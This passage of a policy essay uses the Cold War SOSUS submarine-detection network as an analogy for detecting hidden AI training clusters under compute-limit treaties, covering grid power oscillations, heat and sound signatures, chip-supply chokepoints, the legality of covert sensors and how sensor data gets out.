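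All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten use chip production to estimate an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Of 20.2 million AI chips, Epoch has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remaining 4.5 million is traceable too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. A hidden cluster could not be much larger than that. This limit isn't very reassuring, since a million chips could fill ten clusters of 100,000. They consider a cluster of 100,000 difficult to conceal, but they do not think a verifier could rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

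### Power swings on the grid

A cluster's electrical load resembles submarine noise more closely than its heat does. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) describes demand during training as flat from hour to hour, while the power of a single computing node can jump by thousands of watts within milliseconds. The nodes jump together because, in each step of training, all the chips calculate at high power and then partly idle while they exchange results.

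According to Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, the load of a whole site can swing by tens of megawatts between once a second and once every 20 seconds, or 0.05 to 1 Hz. Faster fluctuations of 5 to 30 Hz can occur during the high-power part of each cycle. In one profile that they use, the load alternates between 50 and 100 percent of its rated value once a second. They treat this as a square wave, which is a sum of pure tones at multiples of the basic frequency. The strength of tone number h is

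A = (4P / hπ) × |sin(hπD)|

where P is half the size of the swing and D the fraction of each cycle spent at high power. A 100 MW site that follows this profile, with half of each cycle at high power, has a P of 25 MW. Its tones have amplitudes of 32 MW at 1 Hz, 11 MW at 3 Hz and 6 MW at 5 Hz. A propeller also produces a basic tone and its multiples, and a monitor could look for this pattern much as a LOFAR operator looked for lines on paper.

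In July 2025, a power line failure in Dominion Energy's territory accidentally revealed a data center's load pattern. The load on another line began to swing by 10 to 15 MW, and operators suspected that the grid was becoming unstable. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) traced the swings to a data center with a capacity of 100 MW, whose load was cycling about 0.4 times a second. The load had been cycling before the failure, but the pattern became obvious when the area's supply was forced through a single line.

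The team then charted frequency against time over the site's first year or so, in effect making a very long LOFAR strip. In the summer of 2024 the load cycled at 0.7 Hz. Later the most common frequency was 0.2 Hz, and the 0.4 Hz pattern appeared only after almost a year. Each pattern lasted at least several days, which would give a monitor plenty of time to pick it out of the noise. But because the frequency changed, the monitor could not search for just one known frequency. The analysis also doesn't identify what the data center was computing, so the swings may not have come from a training run.

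The swings did not travel far. They were clear on the line that fed the site, but at the next major substation they divided among several lines and transformers. At the nearest power plant on the 230-kilovolt network, with four turbines and a capacity of 700 MW, Mishra and colleagues found no relevant response. Even Dominion, which had recorders in its own substations, at first mistook the swings for something else. An outsider without access to those substations would have had much less data.

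A grid can sometimes carry such a signal further. Every large grid has natural frequencies at which power oscillates between regions, and a load that varies at one of them can build up a large oscillation. Krajacic and colleagues find in simulations that the effect depends on where the data center is and how quickly the grid damps disturbances. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) also simulates oscillations that spread over a wide area. A resonating grid would be the closest equivalent on land to the ocean's sound channel. But a monitor can't choose the frequency at which a foreign cluster's load varies, and grid operators work hard to prevent resonance because it can damage equipment or cause blackouts.

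Other machines can produce similar swings. Arc furnaces and smelters have caused forced oscillations for decades, and *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) reports that an official responsible for grid reliability in Texas compared the load of AI data centers to that of steel mills. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) describes a Texas cryptocurrency mine whose load oscillated by 50 MW about 23 times a second in October 2024, and attributes such oscillations at non-AI sites to the control electronics. In *Replicating Real-World 23-Hz Oscillations Caused by Large Electronic Loads*, Fan (2026) reproduced the main features of a 23 Hz event with a feedback-system model, and separate, more detailed simulations closely matched the recorded data. ESIG, a power-grid engineering association, lists both AI training and signals from backup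 power equipment as causes of oscillations.

The Texas case also shows how easily an instrument can give wrong readings. A standard grid monitor, reporting 30 values a second, recorded a 25 MW oscillation at about 7.5 Hz. At that reporting rate, any oscillation faster than 15 Hz appears at a false, lower frequency, so one at 23 Hz appears at around 7 Hz. Filtering inside the monitor had also halved the apparent size of the swing. Only a recorder with a much higher sampling rate gave the correct frequency and size.

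The swings may soon get smaller. Chatterjee and colleagues list limits that North American utilities and grid operators have proposed. The Texas operator would forbid repeated changes of more than 10 MW within five seconds, and the American Transmission Company would limit oscillations above 0.1 Hz to 25 MW from peak to trough. Large data centers would have to smooth their loads to get a grid connection, even if they weren't trying to avoid detection. Their swings could therefore shrink within a few years, whereas Soviet designers took decades to quiet their submarines. A 10 MW cluster could not break either limit even if it switched fully on and off. Its swings would be no larger than the ones that had no relevant effect on the power plant near Dominion's data center.

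### Sound, vibration and electromagnetic emissions

In November 2025, people in Southaven began to complain about noise from xAI's turbines. SELC calls the complaints the first public sign that turbines without a permit were running there. The residents were, in a sense, a passive acoustic network, and they detected turbines that were not in the permit records. But they lived nearby, and what they heard was gas turbines, which are much louder than computers.

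The ocean example gives an idea of how far a cluster's own noise might carry. Suppose that its cooling plant emits a steady tone at 100 Hz with a power of a tenth of a watt, the same as the submarine. In the deep sound channel, the calculated loss over 1,000 kilometers was 97 dB. In the air, sound has no channel of this kind near the ground, so it loses 20 log₁₀ r decibels by spreading over a distance of r meters. The air also absorbs roughly 0.3 dB per kilometer at this frequency. At 27 kilometers the loss is

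20 log₁₀ 27,000 + 0.3 × 27 = 89 + 8 = 97 dB

The tone would weaken as much in 27 kilometers of air as in 1,000 kilometers of ocean. Since the area a sensor covers grows with the square of its range, each microphone array would cover about 1/1,400 as much area as a hydrophone array. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes still air over open ground. Wind and changes of temperature with height often bend sound upward and leave a quiet zone that begins much closer to the source.

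Sound below 20 Hz travels farther than higher-frequency sound because air hardly absorbs it, and winds high in the atmosphere can bend it back down to the ground hundreds of kilometers away. Monitoring stations detect distant explosions this way, but a fan is a far weaker source, and the sound's path depends on the season and the weather.

Fans, pumps and compressors also make the ground vibrate. Soil and rock near the surface weaken the vibration, and many ordinary machines produce the same frequencies. Electric motors often run at speeds set by the grid frequency, so a pump in a waterworks may vibrate at almost the same frequency as one in a data center. SOSUS operators had similar trouble with merchant ships, but an industrial district has many more motors than a shipping lane has ships.

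Computing equipment and its power supplies also give off magnetic fields and radio noise. These fade quickly with distance, and metal walls reduce them further. Any factory's power lines produce similar fields. The data exchange between chips would be a much better sign of training, but it stays on cables inside the site.

For these reasons, Koopmanschap and Barten treat seismic, acoustic and electromagnetic sensing as a way to confirm a suspected facility rather than to search for one. The sensors have to be near the site. They could be most valuable against an underground facility, which cameras can't see, though damping might prevent detection even there. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate a detection range for any of the three methods.

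### Lower thresholds

Whether it matters that small sites are hard to find depends on what an agreement forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, of which four set a strict limit on the computing used for training. The limits run from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. With the same assumptions as before (10^15 operations a second for each chip, 40 percent of it sustained), a cluster would reach them in the following times:

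| H100-equivalents | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |

Remote sensing could help a lot in enforcing a limit of 10^27 FLOP on training runs, but very little in enforcing a limit of 10^24. The sites that satellites tend to miss have fewer than 10,000 chips and would need more than eight years to exceed the higher limit. However, a cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed the lower limit in a month, in a building that looks like a supermarket from above.

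Agreements are likely to move toward the second case, because the limit has to come down as algorithms improve. If the computing required for a dangerous capability fell by a factor of three each year, a model that needs 100,000 chips now would need about 10,000 in two years and about 1,000 in four. The U.S. Navy's targets also grew quieter, but it could respond with better arrays and processing. Sharper images would not solve the problem of identifying a small data center, because it looks like an ordinary building.

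### Distributed training and concealment

A developer can also divide a training run among several sites, though companies have had little reason to do this when one site was big enough. In late 2025, Epoch AI expected that the largest training run in two years' time would need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and that Microsoft's planned Fairwater data center would have room for twice that many. It guessed that single-site training would remain normal over that period because data centers were growing fast enough. This forecast was about companies with no reason to hide their training runs, and a government that wanted to avoid detection might accept the extra points of failure that come with connecting several sites.

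Dividing a cluster of 10,000 chips among ten sites makes each site too small for satellites to find reliably, but it also gives the verifier ten chances to find one. Suppose that a network would find the single large site with a probability of 90 percent and each small site with a probability of 5 percent, independently. The chance of finding at least one of the ten is then 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. Dividing the cluster would therefore help the violator considerably, but less than the 5 percent figure suggests. Ten sites also need more staff and more deliveries, any of which could reveal the project.

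A government that wants to hide a cluster cannot eliminate its heat, but it can place the cluster among other industries, where heat, noise and heavy power lines are normal. It can also keep the load off the public grid by generating electricity on site, which Koopmanschap and Barten regard as a fairly simple way to defeat power monitoring. On-site generation may not look suspicious, since American companies are considering off-grid supply just to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

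Taking a cluster off the grid can replace a faint signature with several strong ones, as xAI's sites in the Memphis area suggest. A gas turbine that turns 40 percent of its fuel into electricity burns 250 MW of gas to supply 100 MW of power, and all 250 MW eventually becomes heat. xAI's turbines were easy to count from the air, their exhaust showed up on thermal cameras, and at Southaven their noise bothered the neighbors. xAI wasn't trying to hide them, and a government would presumably take more care.

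### A steady source without a channel

Of the three conditions that made SOSUS possible, large clusters satisfy the first better than many submarines did. A diesel submarine could run silently on its batteries for hours and still carry out its mission, but a cluster cannot train a model without using power and shedding heat. Clusters only partly meet the condition that the signal must stand out from its background. Above about 10 MW, the cooling equipment is unusual enough for a satellite image to be informative, but well below that it is not.

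No medium carries a training cluster's emissions to distant sensors as well as the ocean carried submarine noise to SOSUS. Light comes closest, since it reaches a satellite hundreds of kilometers up with little loss on a clear day. But a satellite with a high-resolution camera photographs a limited area at a time and then moves on, so it cannot monitor a whole region for months as a hydrophone array did. Ground sensors beyond the horizon cannot use that light either. The grid carries a cluster's power swings beyond the site but divides them among its branches, and sound fades over tens of kilometers at best.

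SOSUS monitored large parts of two oceans with about twenty shore stations. If a ground sensor could identify a training cluster from 10 kilometers away, which is a generous assumption, it would cover 314 square kilometers. Covering a country the size of China would take about 30,000 such sensors.

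## Where the sensors can stand

To cover an ocean from about twenty shore stations, the U.S. Navy had to find sites where the seabed had the right depth and shape and a friendly government controlled the nearest shore. A network of ground sensors for finding hidden data centers would need far more sites, nearly all of them inside the rival's country.

### Slopes, seamounts and a crack off Grand Turk

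An array worked best near the depth of the deep sound channel, but the seabed rarely lies at that depth. The shelf around a continent is usually less than 200 meters deep, far above the channel, while most of the open ocean floor is thousands of meters below it. The Navy therefore looked for sites on continental slopes, where the shelf drops to the deep ocean, and on seamounts, which are underwater mountains.

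Flicker adds that an array had to be level and straight, because beamforming relies on the exact position of each hydrophone. At 100 Hz, a hydrophone 7.5 meters closer to the source than it should be is half a wavelength out of step, so its signal cancels part of the total. Engineers needed very accurate depth charts before laying an array, and they measured its shape afterward.

According to Howard, the Navy laid arrays at right angles to the direction from which it expected sound to arrive. A line of hydrophones separates directions best straight out to its side. For sound arriving 60 degrees away from that direction, a 305-meter array performs like an array half that length, and its beam at 100 Hz widens from 3 degrees to 6. A straight array also can't show whether sound came from its left or right, but this hardly mattered on a continental slope, because one side was land.

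Early cables reached only about 100 nautical miles, so the slope had to be close to shore. Merrill, a retired sonar engineer, says the Navy chose places where the edge of the shelf came nearest to land. Some sites needed 10 or 20 miles of cable and others 100. The limit on cable length explains the Navy's early interest in Sable Island, a sandbar 43 kilometers long and 1.2 kilometers wide off Nova Scotia. *Too Wet, Too Steep, and Covered with Shifting, Unstable Sand* (Coombs, 2025) draws on Canadian files released in 2024, which show that American officials expected the island to offer the shortest cable run to deep water of any land in the region. The Navy eventually built the station at Shelburne, on the mainland.

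To get its charts, the Navy set up a survey group with three ships, but the depth sounders of the time could not resolve small features. In the summer of 1954 a cable ship laid an array off Grand Turk, in the West Indies, in about 1,000 fathoms (1,800 meters) of water, and the array ended up in a crack in the surface of a seamount. According to the U.S. Navy's history, the Navy had to abandon it and find another place. Of the first three stations, Grand Turk was the second to open but the last to start operating, in June 1955.

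### From an ocean basin to a strait

By the end of the 1950s, the Atlantic stations formed a semicircle from Barbados to Nova Scotia, open toward the deep basin west of the Mid-Atlantic Ridge. Stations far apart on the curve could detect the same submarine from very different directions, so their bearings crossed at a wide angle and located it more accurately.

In 1953, American officials had described a more modest plan to Canada, for a barrier along the east coast that would detect submarines up to 400 nautical miles from each shore station. They admitted that they did not yet know whether it was feasible. The 1962 detection from Barbados, at more than seven times that distance, suggested that the stations could monitor the whole basin.

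In 1965, according to Howard, the Navy's leaders decided to place arrays as near to Soviet home waters as they could. They looked for choke points, narrow passages that submarines had to use. A station at Keflavik, Iceland, opened in March 1966 to watch the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. The Soviet Northern Fleet was based on the Kola Peninsula, near Norway, and its usual route to the Atlantic ran through this gap. A detection there gave plenty of warning, since a submarine at 10 knots takes about ten days to get from Iceland to New York.

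A choke point also reduces the number of sensors, because the monitor has to guard a line instead of an area. If each sensor has a range r, then

sensors for a line of length L = L / 2r

sensors for an area A = A / πr²

The gap is about 300 kilometers wide between Greenland and Iceland and about 800 between Iceland and Scotland. A line of 55 sensors, each with a range of only 10 kilometers, could cover those 1,100 kilometers. The Navy would have needed more than 120,000 of them to cover the whole North Atlantic, which is roughly 40 million square kilometers.

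Some straits were still poor sites. In the early 1970s Canada tried an array across Lancaster Sound, part of the Northwest Passage. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Canada and SOSUS* reports that pack ice dragging along the bottom regularly cut the cable to shore. Canada abandoned the attempt and concluded that few submarines were likely to risk those shallow, icy waters.

### The submarines that stayed home

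In 1973 the Soviet Union introduced the Delta-class missile submarine. American analysts had predicted that it would be much quieter than earlier classes, but it was not. The Keflavik station made the first SOSUS detection of a Delta in 1974, according to the log by Castillo and colleagues. The submarine's missiles made it difficult to monitor.

Early Soviet submarine missiles had ranges of 350 to 1,600 nautical miles, according to Merrill, and later ones reached about 4,900. Washington is about 3,600 nautical miles from Murmansk. A submarine with the older missiles had to pass through the gap and cross much of the Atlantic before it could threaten Washington, while one with the newer missiles could fire from the Barents Sea. Merrill dates this change to the mid-1980s, but Howard's date of 1973 fits better with the detection at Keflavik.

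Howard also attributes the change in Soviet behavior to the United States announcing that it would try to sink Soviet missile submarines at the start of a war. The Soviet Navy responded by keeping them in home waters or under the Arctic ice, where its other forces could protect them. Some reportedly carried out their patrols without leaving port.

The arrays still worked, and the Navy kept using them against other Soviet submarines, whose missions required them to cross the barrier. But the barrier was useful only against submarines that had to cross it, and a longer-range missile let the ones that most threatened American cities stay behind it.

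### Fixed sensors and a fixed target

SOSUS used fixed sensors to detect moving targets. A submarine that was out of range one day might come within range later, and one heading for the Atlantic eventually had to pass the sensors. A data center doesn't move, so a fixed sensor that is too far away to detect it on the first day will always be too far away.

An illustrative calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that an array can detect its target at up to 1,000 kilometers over a half-circle. It covers

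½ × π × 1,000² = 1.57 million square kilometers

By comparison, a ground sensor with a range of 10 kilometers covers 314 square kilometers. China's area is about 9.6 million square kilometers.

| Sensor (illustrative) | Area covered, square km | Number needed for China |
|---|---|---|
| Array with a 1,000 km range over a half-circle | 1,570,000 | 7 |
| Ground sensor, 20 km range | 1,257 | 7,600 |
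| Ground sensor, 10 km range | 314 | 30,600 |
| Ground sensor, 5 km range | 79 | 122,000 |

The counts of ground sensors are too low because circles can't cover a surface without overlapping. Even the most efficient pattern needs 21 percent more, which raises the count for sensors with a 10-kilometer range from 30,600 to about 37,000. Even 30,600 sensors, each raising one false alarm a year, would give analysts 84 a day to deal with.

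A monitor could leave out land that no data center could use, such as high mountains, and put more sensors near power lines and industry. This would reduce the number of sensors needed, perhaps by a lot. But the places most worth watching are near industry, where each sensor has the shortest useful range because it has to distinguish a data center from other machines.

It makes more sense to move the sensor when the target stays put. A thousand of the 10-kilometer sensors, each moved to a new place every day, could search all of China in about a month. No rival would allow that on the ground, but a satellite can do something similar from orbit. It can also return to the same building for years, and a week's gap in coverage does little harm because the building will still be there.

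Watching a known site is much easier than finding a hidden one. One sensor within range is enough, and a few more can confirm what it detects. The monitor can learn the site's normal pattern and look for departures from it, and one false alarm a year is tolerable. Nuclear verification also separates finding sites from inspecting them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) describes a system in which national intelligence agencies give tips to international inspectors about possible undeclared facilities, and the inspectors then investigate. An earlier version concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones, although each weapons program behind them was discovered by outsiders or abandoned by its government before it produced a bomb.

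### Three possible straits on land

A data center stays in one place, but its electricity, data and chips come from outside. Any of these could serve as a chokepoint, as straits did for SOSUS, if every large cluster depended on it and the monitor could observe it from somewhere outside the rival's control.

Electricity passes the first test fairly well. A cluster on the public grid takes all its power through a substation, and a very large one needs high-voltage lines and heavy transformers. But each site has its own connection, so a sensor at one substation would reveal only what is connected there, whereas a whole fleet passed through the Greenland gap. The substation also stands on the rival's territory, and its operator answers to the rival's government.

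Some clusters avoid the grid. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that American developers are building dedicated power plants next to data centers faster than developers in most other major economies. These plants still depend on scarce gas turbines, so a monitor could try to track turbines instead of grid connections, but turbines have many other buyers.

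Fiber-optic cables are less useful, because a training run needs little traffic with the outside world. The heavy traffic is between the chips inside the building. A set of 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments on which language models train), at about four bytes each, takes up 60 terabytes and fits on three large hard drives. The finished model might have a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which take up 2 terabytes at two bytes each. Video would need much more space, but training doesn't require a steady flow of data through an international cable.

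If a run were divided among several sites that had to exchange 2 terabytes every 100 seconds, each site would need a link of about 160 gigabits a second. A network operator might notice those links, but they would run entirely within the country, where the operator is unlikely to help a foreign monitor.

The chip supply chain is the closest equivalent to a strait. Most advanced chips come from one company in Taiwan, so many clusters depend on the same factories, which are outside the territory of the states whose clusters a verifier would most want to watch. A monitor there could compare serial numbers, sales records and customs declarations, and would not need a passive sensor. It would need the cooperation of the company and its government, much as the Navy needed Iceland's.

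Chips pass through this chokepoint far less often than submarines passed through theirs. Suppose a barrier detects 30 percent of passages, each independently. A submarine that passes ten times has a 97 percent chance of being detected at least once. A consignment of chips that passes once has a 30 percent chance, and the chips can then run for years. Ten thousand H100 chips in standard servers of eight weigh about 160 tonnes, or only about eight truckloads. Brookings notes that such chips are portable enough to smuggle, unlike Cerebras's much larger WSE-3.

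These odds would be better against a big project, because it would probably need many shipments, each of which might attract attention, and would have to replace its chips as they failed or became obsolete. Monitoring would still miss chips that left the factory before it began. A state that learned to make enough advanced chips of its own would be in the position of the Soviet Navy after the Delta, since its supplies would no longer have to pass the barrier.

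### Permission to come ashore

The Navy needed permission for many of its stations. In July 1951 American negotiators obtained a site on Eleuthera from Britain, which then governed the Bahamas. Britain also governed Bermuda, Grand Turk, Antigua and Barbados, so agreement with one ally gave the Navy access to much of the semicircle. The station at Argentia, in Newfoundland, stood on an American base that dated from a 1941 agreement with Britain.

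Canada was more careful. The United States asked in November 1952 to survey the waters around Sable Island. The Canadian chiefs of staff had no military objection, but the cabinet's defense committee did not give final approval until May 1953. It approved only the survey, not any construction, and insisted that the two navies do the work together.

The Navy had planned to bring an array off Vancouver Island ashore in Canada, but after a change of government Canada ruled out the station. Engineers redesigned the cable and ran it to Pacific Beach in Washington State, whose station then handled two arrays. The refusal meant the project required more money and effort, but it left no gap in coverage because the United States had its own coast nearby.

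Merrill quotes a 1981 list of 36 SOSUS installations, in countries as far apart as Norway, Turkey, Japan and the Philippines. That number may be too high, because the veterans' log shows fewer than 20 shore facilities open at the end of that year, though its editor removed classified material. Either way, the network relied on many allies.

Allies can also host land-based sensors. In the 1970s the United States followed Soviet missile tests from two stations in northern Iran. It lost both in the 1979 revolution, just before the Senate was to consider a new arms treaty, and China later agreed to host replacements. These stations worked because a missile climbs high enough for a distant receiver to pick up its radio signals, but a data center would remain below that receiver's horizon.

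For data centers, friendly neighbors would therefore add very little. China has about 22,000 kilometers of land border. If every neighbor, including Russia and North Korea, allowed sensors with a range of 10 kilometers along the entire border, the sensors would cover at most 220,000 square kilometers, or about 2 percent of the country. Covering the rest would require sensors inside China.

### Listening devices on the seabed

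The law of the sea often allows a state to place sensors off another country's coast without that country's consent. Under the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a state may claim sovereignty over a territorial sea of up to 12 nautical miles. When SOSUS began, the United States and Britain recognized only 3. The Navy could put an array beyond that limit, and it needed the host's agreement mainly for the last stretch of cable and the station on land.

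Farther out, a coastal state has rights over the natural resources of its continental shelf, but other states may lay cables there. The convention does not mention military listening devices. Naval powers such as the United States take this to mean that they may place such devices on another state's shelf, as long as the devices do not interfere with its resources. But Brazil and several other states have declared that any installation on their shelf needs their consent, whatever its purpose. No international court has settled the matter.

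In 1969 the Soviet Union proposed to prohibit all military uses of the seabed. The United States objected, in part because the ban would have covered its submarine surveillance systems. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 prohibits only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, so it does not cover hydrophones.

### Sensors on a rival's soil

Land has no equivalent of the high seas. Apart from Antarctica and a few strips of desert, every place a sensor could stand belongs to some state. An embassy gives a government a little protected ground in a rival's capital, but the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations lets diplomats gather information only by lawful means. Few large clusters are likely to be within 10 kilometers of an embassy anyway.

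No treaty prohibits peacetime espionage in general. Nearly every state punishes foreign spies under its own criminal law, and nearly every state that can spy does. Some lawyers conclude that international law permits spying, because it allows whatever it does not forbid. Others argue that the legality of spying depends on how a state does it. On this view, photographing a site from orbit is lawful because no state owns outer space, while sending agents across a border to plant a device violates the other state's sovereignty. A third group thinks that international law does not address spying at all.

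The second view has the most support in case law. In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Three weeks later the Royal Navy swept the channel without Albania's permission, which Britain defended partly as a way to secure the mines as evidence. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the deaths, but it also ruled unanimously that the sweep had violated Albanian sovereignty. A state that planted a sensor to prove a treaty violation would have a similar excuse, and the court rejected Britain's even though Albania was at fault.

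Corfu involved warships, however, and a small hidden device is a less obvious intrusion. In a closer case, Timor-Leste accused Australia in 2013 of planting listening devices in Timorese government offices in 2004, during negotiations over oil and gas. Timor-Leste began an arbitration over the bugging and took Australia to the International Court of Justice over documents that Australian agents had seized from its lawyer. The two governments ended both cases by agreement, so nobody ruled on whether the bugging was lawful.

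### What arms-control treaties protect

A verification agreement could change the legal position by protecting some kinds of monitoring. The model is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. Article XII required each side to use its national technical means of verification "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". It also barred each side from interfering with the other's technical means when they operated this way, and from using deliberate concealment that impeded them. Later agreements, including the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the 2010 New START treaty, repeat the phrase about international law.

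None of these treaties defines national technical means. Everyone understood the term to include satellites, but the wording does not restrict it to them. A state could therefore argue that a ground sensor qualifies because it is technical, belongs to the nation and serves verification. But the treaties protect only monitoring that respects international law, and planting a device on foreign soil without permission probably does not. Under the most likely reading, a government that found such a device could remove it and show it to the press without violating the treaties.

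The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests makes the limit more explicit. It lets states use information from national technical means, but requires them to respect state sovereignty. When China signed, it declared that it opposed any espionage or human intelligence that infringed its sovereignty in the name of verification. China would probably not accept a weaker clause for AI data centers.

The promise not to conceal could help a monitor more than any number of hidden sensors. It would prohibit disguising cooling equipment from satellites, for example. But the 1972 treaty exempts construction practices that were already in use when it was signed. Companies already put their computers in plain buildings, so an agreement that copied this exemption would still allow ordinary-looking data centers.

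If the parties agreed to put sensors near each other's clusters, the legal problem would disappear, as it did for the public stations that monitor nuclear tests, but the sensors would no longer be covert.

### Tenants and neighbors

A state can also get close to a rival's computers by renting or buying property. In 2024 the US government closed a Chinese-owned data center near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming because officials feared that China would use it to spy on the base. Shah and Feldman (2026) argue in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that a similar danger exists inside data centers. Many operators rent out space in one building to several companies, an arrangement called colocation. More than nine in ten public data centers work this way, and they hold about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. Chinese and American companies can therefore have equipment a few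 inches apart, and a tenant or technician could plant a device near a neighbor's servers.

Shah and Feldman describe what a tenant could do but cite no case in which one did it, and they worry about the theft of models, not verification. Still, the access they describe is what a covert monitor would need, and it is available in some third countries. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are spending billions on data centers in Southeast Asia, where American companies are also looking for space.

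Third countries could do more than tolerate a foreign tenant. As Brookings points out, a data center operates under the law of the country where it stands, and that country's government may be able to compel the operator to disclose data. A host that wanted to help a verifier could also read the power meter or send an inspector. This would be much closer to the role of Iceland or Barbados than any arrangement available inside China or the United States. But a government hiding a forbidden cluster would be unlikely to put it in a country that might cooperate with the other side, and even less likely to rent spare racks there to outsiders.

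Governments have been inconsistent about blocking this kind of access. The US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 that cloud companies verify who uses their servers to train AI models, and in January 2025 it issued a rule on where companies could store a model's parameters and how they had to protect them. Shah and Feldman consider both efforts dead. In early 2026 the Trump administration also shelved a measure to restrict the sale of Chinese equipment for American data centers.

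The risk of physical attack gives governments another reason to keep foreign sensors away. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East. A sensor that shows when a cluster is running, and which of its cooling units matter most, could also help someone choose a target. Baker points out that states have accepted comparable risks before. Nearly all of them have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

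## What dedicated cable provided

Even a well-placed sensor is useful only if its data reaches someone who can interpret it. The U.S. Navy connected its SOSUS arrays to shore with dedicated cables, which solved several problems at once. With a hidden sensor on land, each problem would need its own solution, and solving one often makes another worse.

### From telephone wire to optical fiber

The Navy borrowed most of its cable technology from the telephone industry. Bell Laboratories designed the equipment, and its sister company Western Electric built and installed it. According to the U.S. Navy's history, an early trial at Sandy Hook, New Jersey, used a few hydrophones in shallow water, connected by cable to an Army building. Rough range tests there suggested surveillance was feasible, even with heavy shipping nearby.

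One of the three main contracts of June 1952 paid for a new or larger cable plant. The Simplex Cable Company expanded to supply the project, which had the cover name Caesar. The Navy also took over a cable ship, renamed it *Neptune*, and fitted it with cable drums 15 feet in diameter and bow wheels 12 feet across, the largest in existence.

The first cables carried the signals from the 40 hydrophones over many pairs of wires. A signal weakens along a wire, so the station had to be close to its array. Published limits for this type of cable range from about 100 to 150 nautical miles.

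In 1962 Bell Laboratories installed a prototype at Eleuthera that used coaxial cable, which has one central conductor inside a metal tube. Equipment at the array shifted the signal from each of the 40 hydrophones to its own frequency band and sent them all along the conductor together, and equipment on shore separated them. Telephone companies already used this method, called multiplexing, to put many calls on one cable. SOSUS needed little of the cable's capacity, because 40 signals, each 500 Hz wide, take up 20 kHz, about as much as five telephone calls. The new cable also let the Navy place arrays farther out in the ocean basins.

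In September 1972 the Navy installed a newer coaxial cable, also based on a commercial design, at Centerville Beach in California. Optical fiber followed in June 1994.

### Closing the stations

Once the signals reached shore, the Navy could send them elsewhere. According to the log by Castillo and colleagues, Western Electric installed data relays over land lines in both oceans' commands in 1966, and the two headquarters received their own analyzers and displays. The Navy opened a large processing center at Dam Neck, Virginia, in 1980 and another at Ford Island, Hawaii, in 1981.

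Many stations could then close while their arrays kept working. The Midway station closed in 1981, and its data went to another station in Hawaii and later to Ford Island. When Point Sur closed in 1984, its data went to Centerville Beach. Centerville Beach closed in 1993, and its data went to Whidbey Island in Washington State. The station in Britain closed in 2009, and Dam Neck took over its arrays. About 600 sailors then staffed the whole system, down from about 4,000 people in the late 1980s.

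When the Bermuda station closed in 1992, its data went to Dam Neck by satellite. A satellite dish on a friendly island could transmit openly without revealing where the hydrophones lay. The Navy needed a cable to bring the data ashore, but it had a choice of links from there.

### Storms, faults and cuts

Cables and shore stations were also exposed to damage. In March 1962 a storm destroyed the station at Cape May, New Jersey. The Navy opened a replacement at Lewes, across the mouth of Delaware Bay, and had the array running again on 1 May.

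Underwater faults could be harder to repair. They stopped an array at Shelburne in 1975 and another at Cape Hatteras in 1980. An array at Argentia failed in 1987, four years after it entered service, and the Navy pulled it up and sent it back to the factory. In June 1996 a fault shut down three arrays at Keflavik, and the Navy closed the station that year. The log doesn't list the causes of these faults.

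An enemy can also damage a cable deliberately. MarineLink's *NATO Allies Disrupt Russian Subsea Cable Sabotage Exercise* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 Russian submersibles near Svalbard practiced using a weapon designed to disable seabed cables without leaving evidence. British, Norwegian and American forces confronted the Russian vessels and stopped them from finishing the exercise. The account comes from two unnamed Western officials.

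### Four functions of one cable

First, the cable delivered continuous raw data. A LOFAR operator needed minutes of unbroken signal to see a faint line. Because the signals came ashore unprocessed, the Navy could also improve an old array by replacing only the equipment on land. From 1962 it fitted its stations with digital spectrum analyzers, and from 1966 with finer ones. In 1969 Lewes received a new beamformer.

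Second, a cable can carry power. A long coaxial cable needs amplifiers along its route, and the conductor that carries the signals can also supply them with current from shore. An array powered this way can work for years without a battery.

Third, the cable made radio unnecessary at the array, so there was no transmission for a Soviet ship to intercept.

Finally, the cable gave the Navy good reason to believe that the data came from its own array. The Navy had laid both the array and the cable, and it guarded the building where the cable ended. To replace the signal, someone would have had to reach the cable. This did not prove what had made a sound, since an enemy could in principle play a recording into the water.

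### Why the link gives a hidden sensor away

A hidden sensor near a foreign data center could send its data by radio, send it along a wire, or store it for someone to collect. Each option lacks something that the SOSUS cable provided.

A radio transmission can reveal the sensor, because a security service with two receivers can locate it by crossed bearings, as SOSUS located submarines. Shorter transmissions reduce this risk but carry less data. If a small array produced as much data as 40 hydrophones sampled 1,000 times a second at 16 bits, it would generate about 7 gigabytes a day, which would take 15 hours to send at one megabit a second. A daily summary of 1,000 bytes would take less than a hundredth of a second, but analysts would have to rely on the sensor's analysis because they could not check the raw signal to see whether a suspicious tone came from a waterworks.

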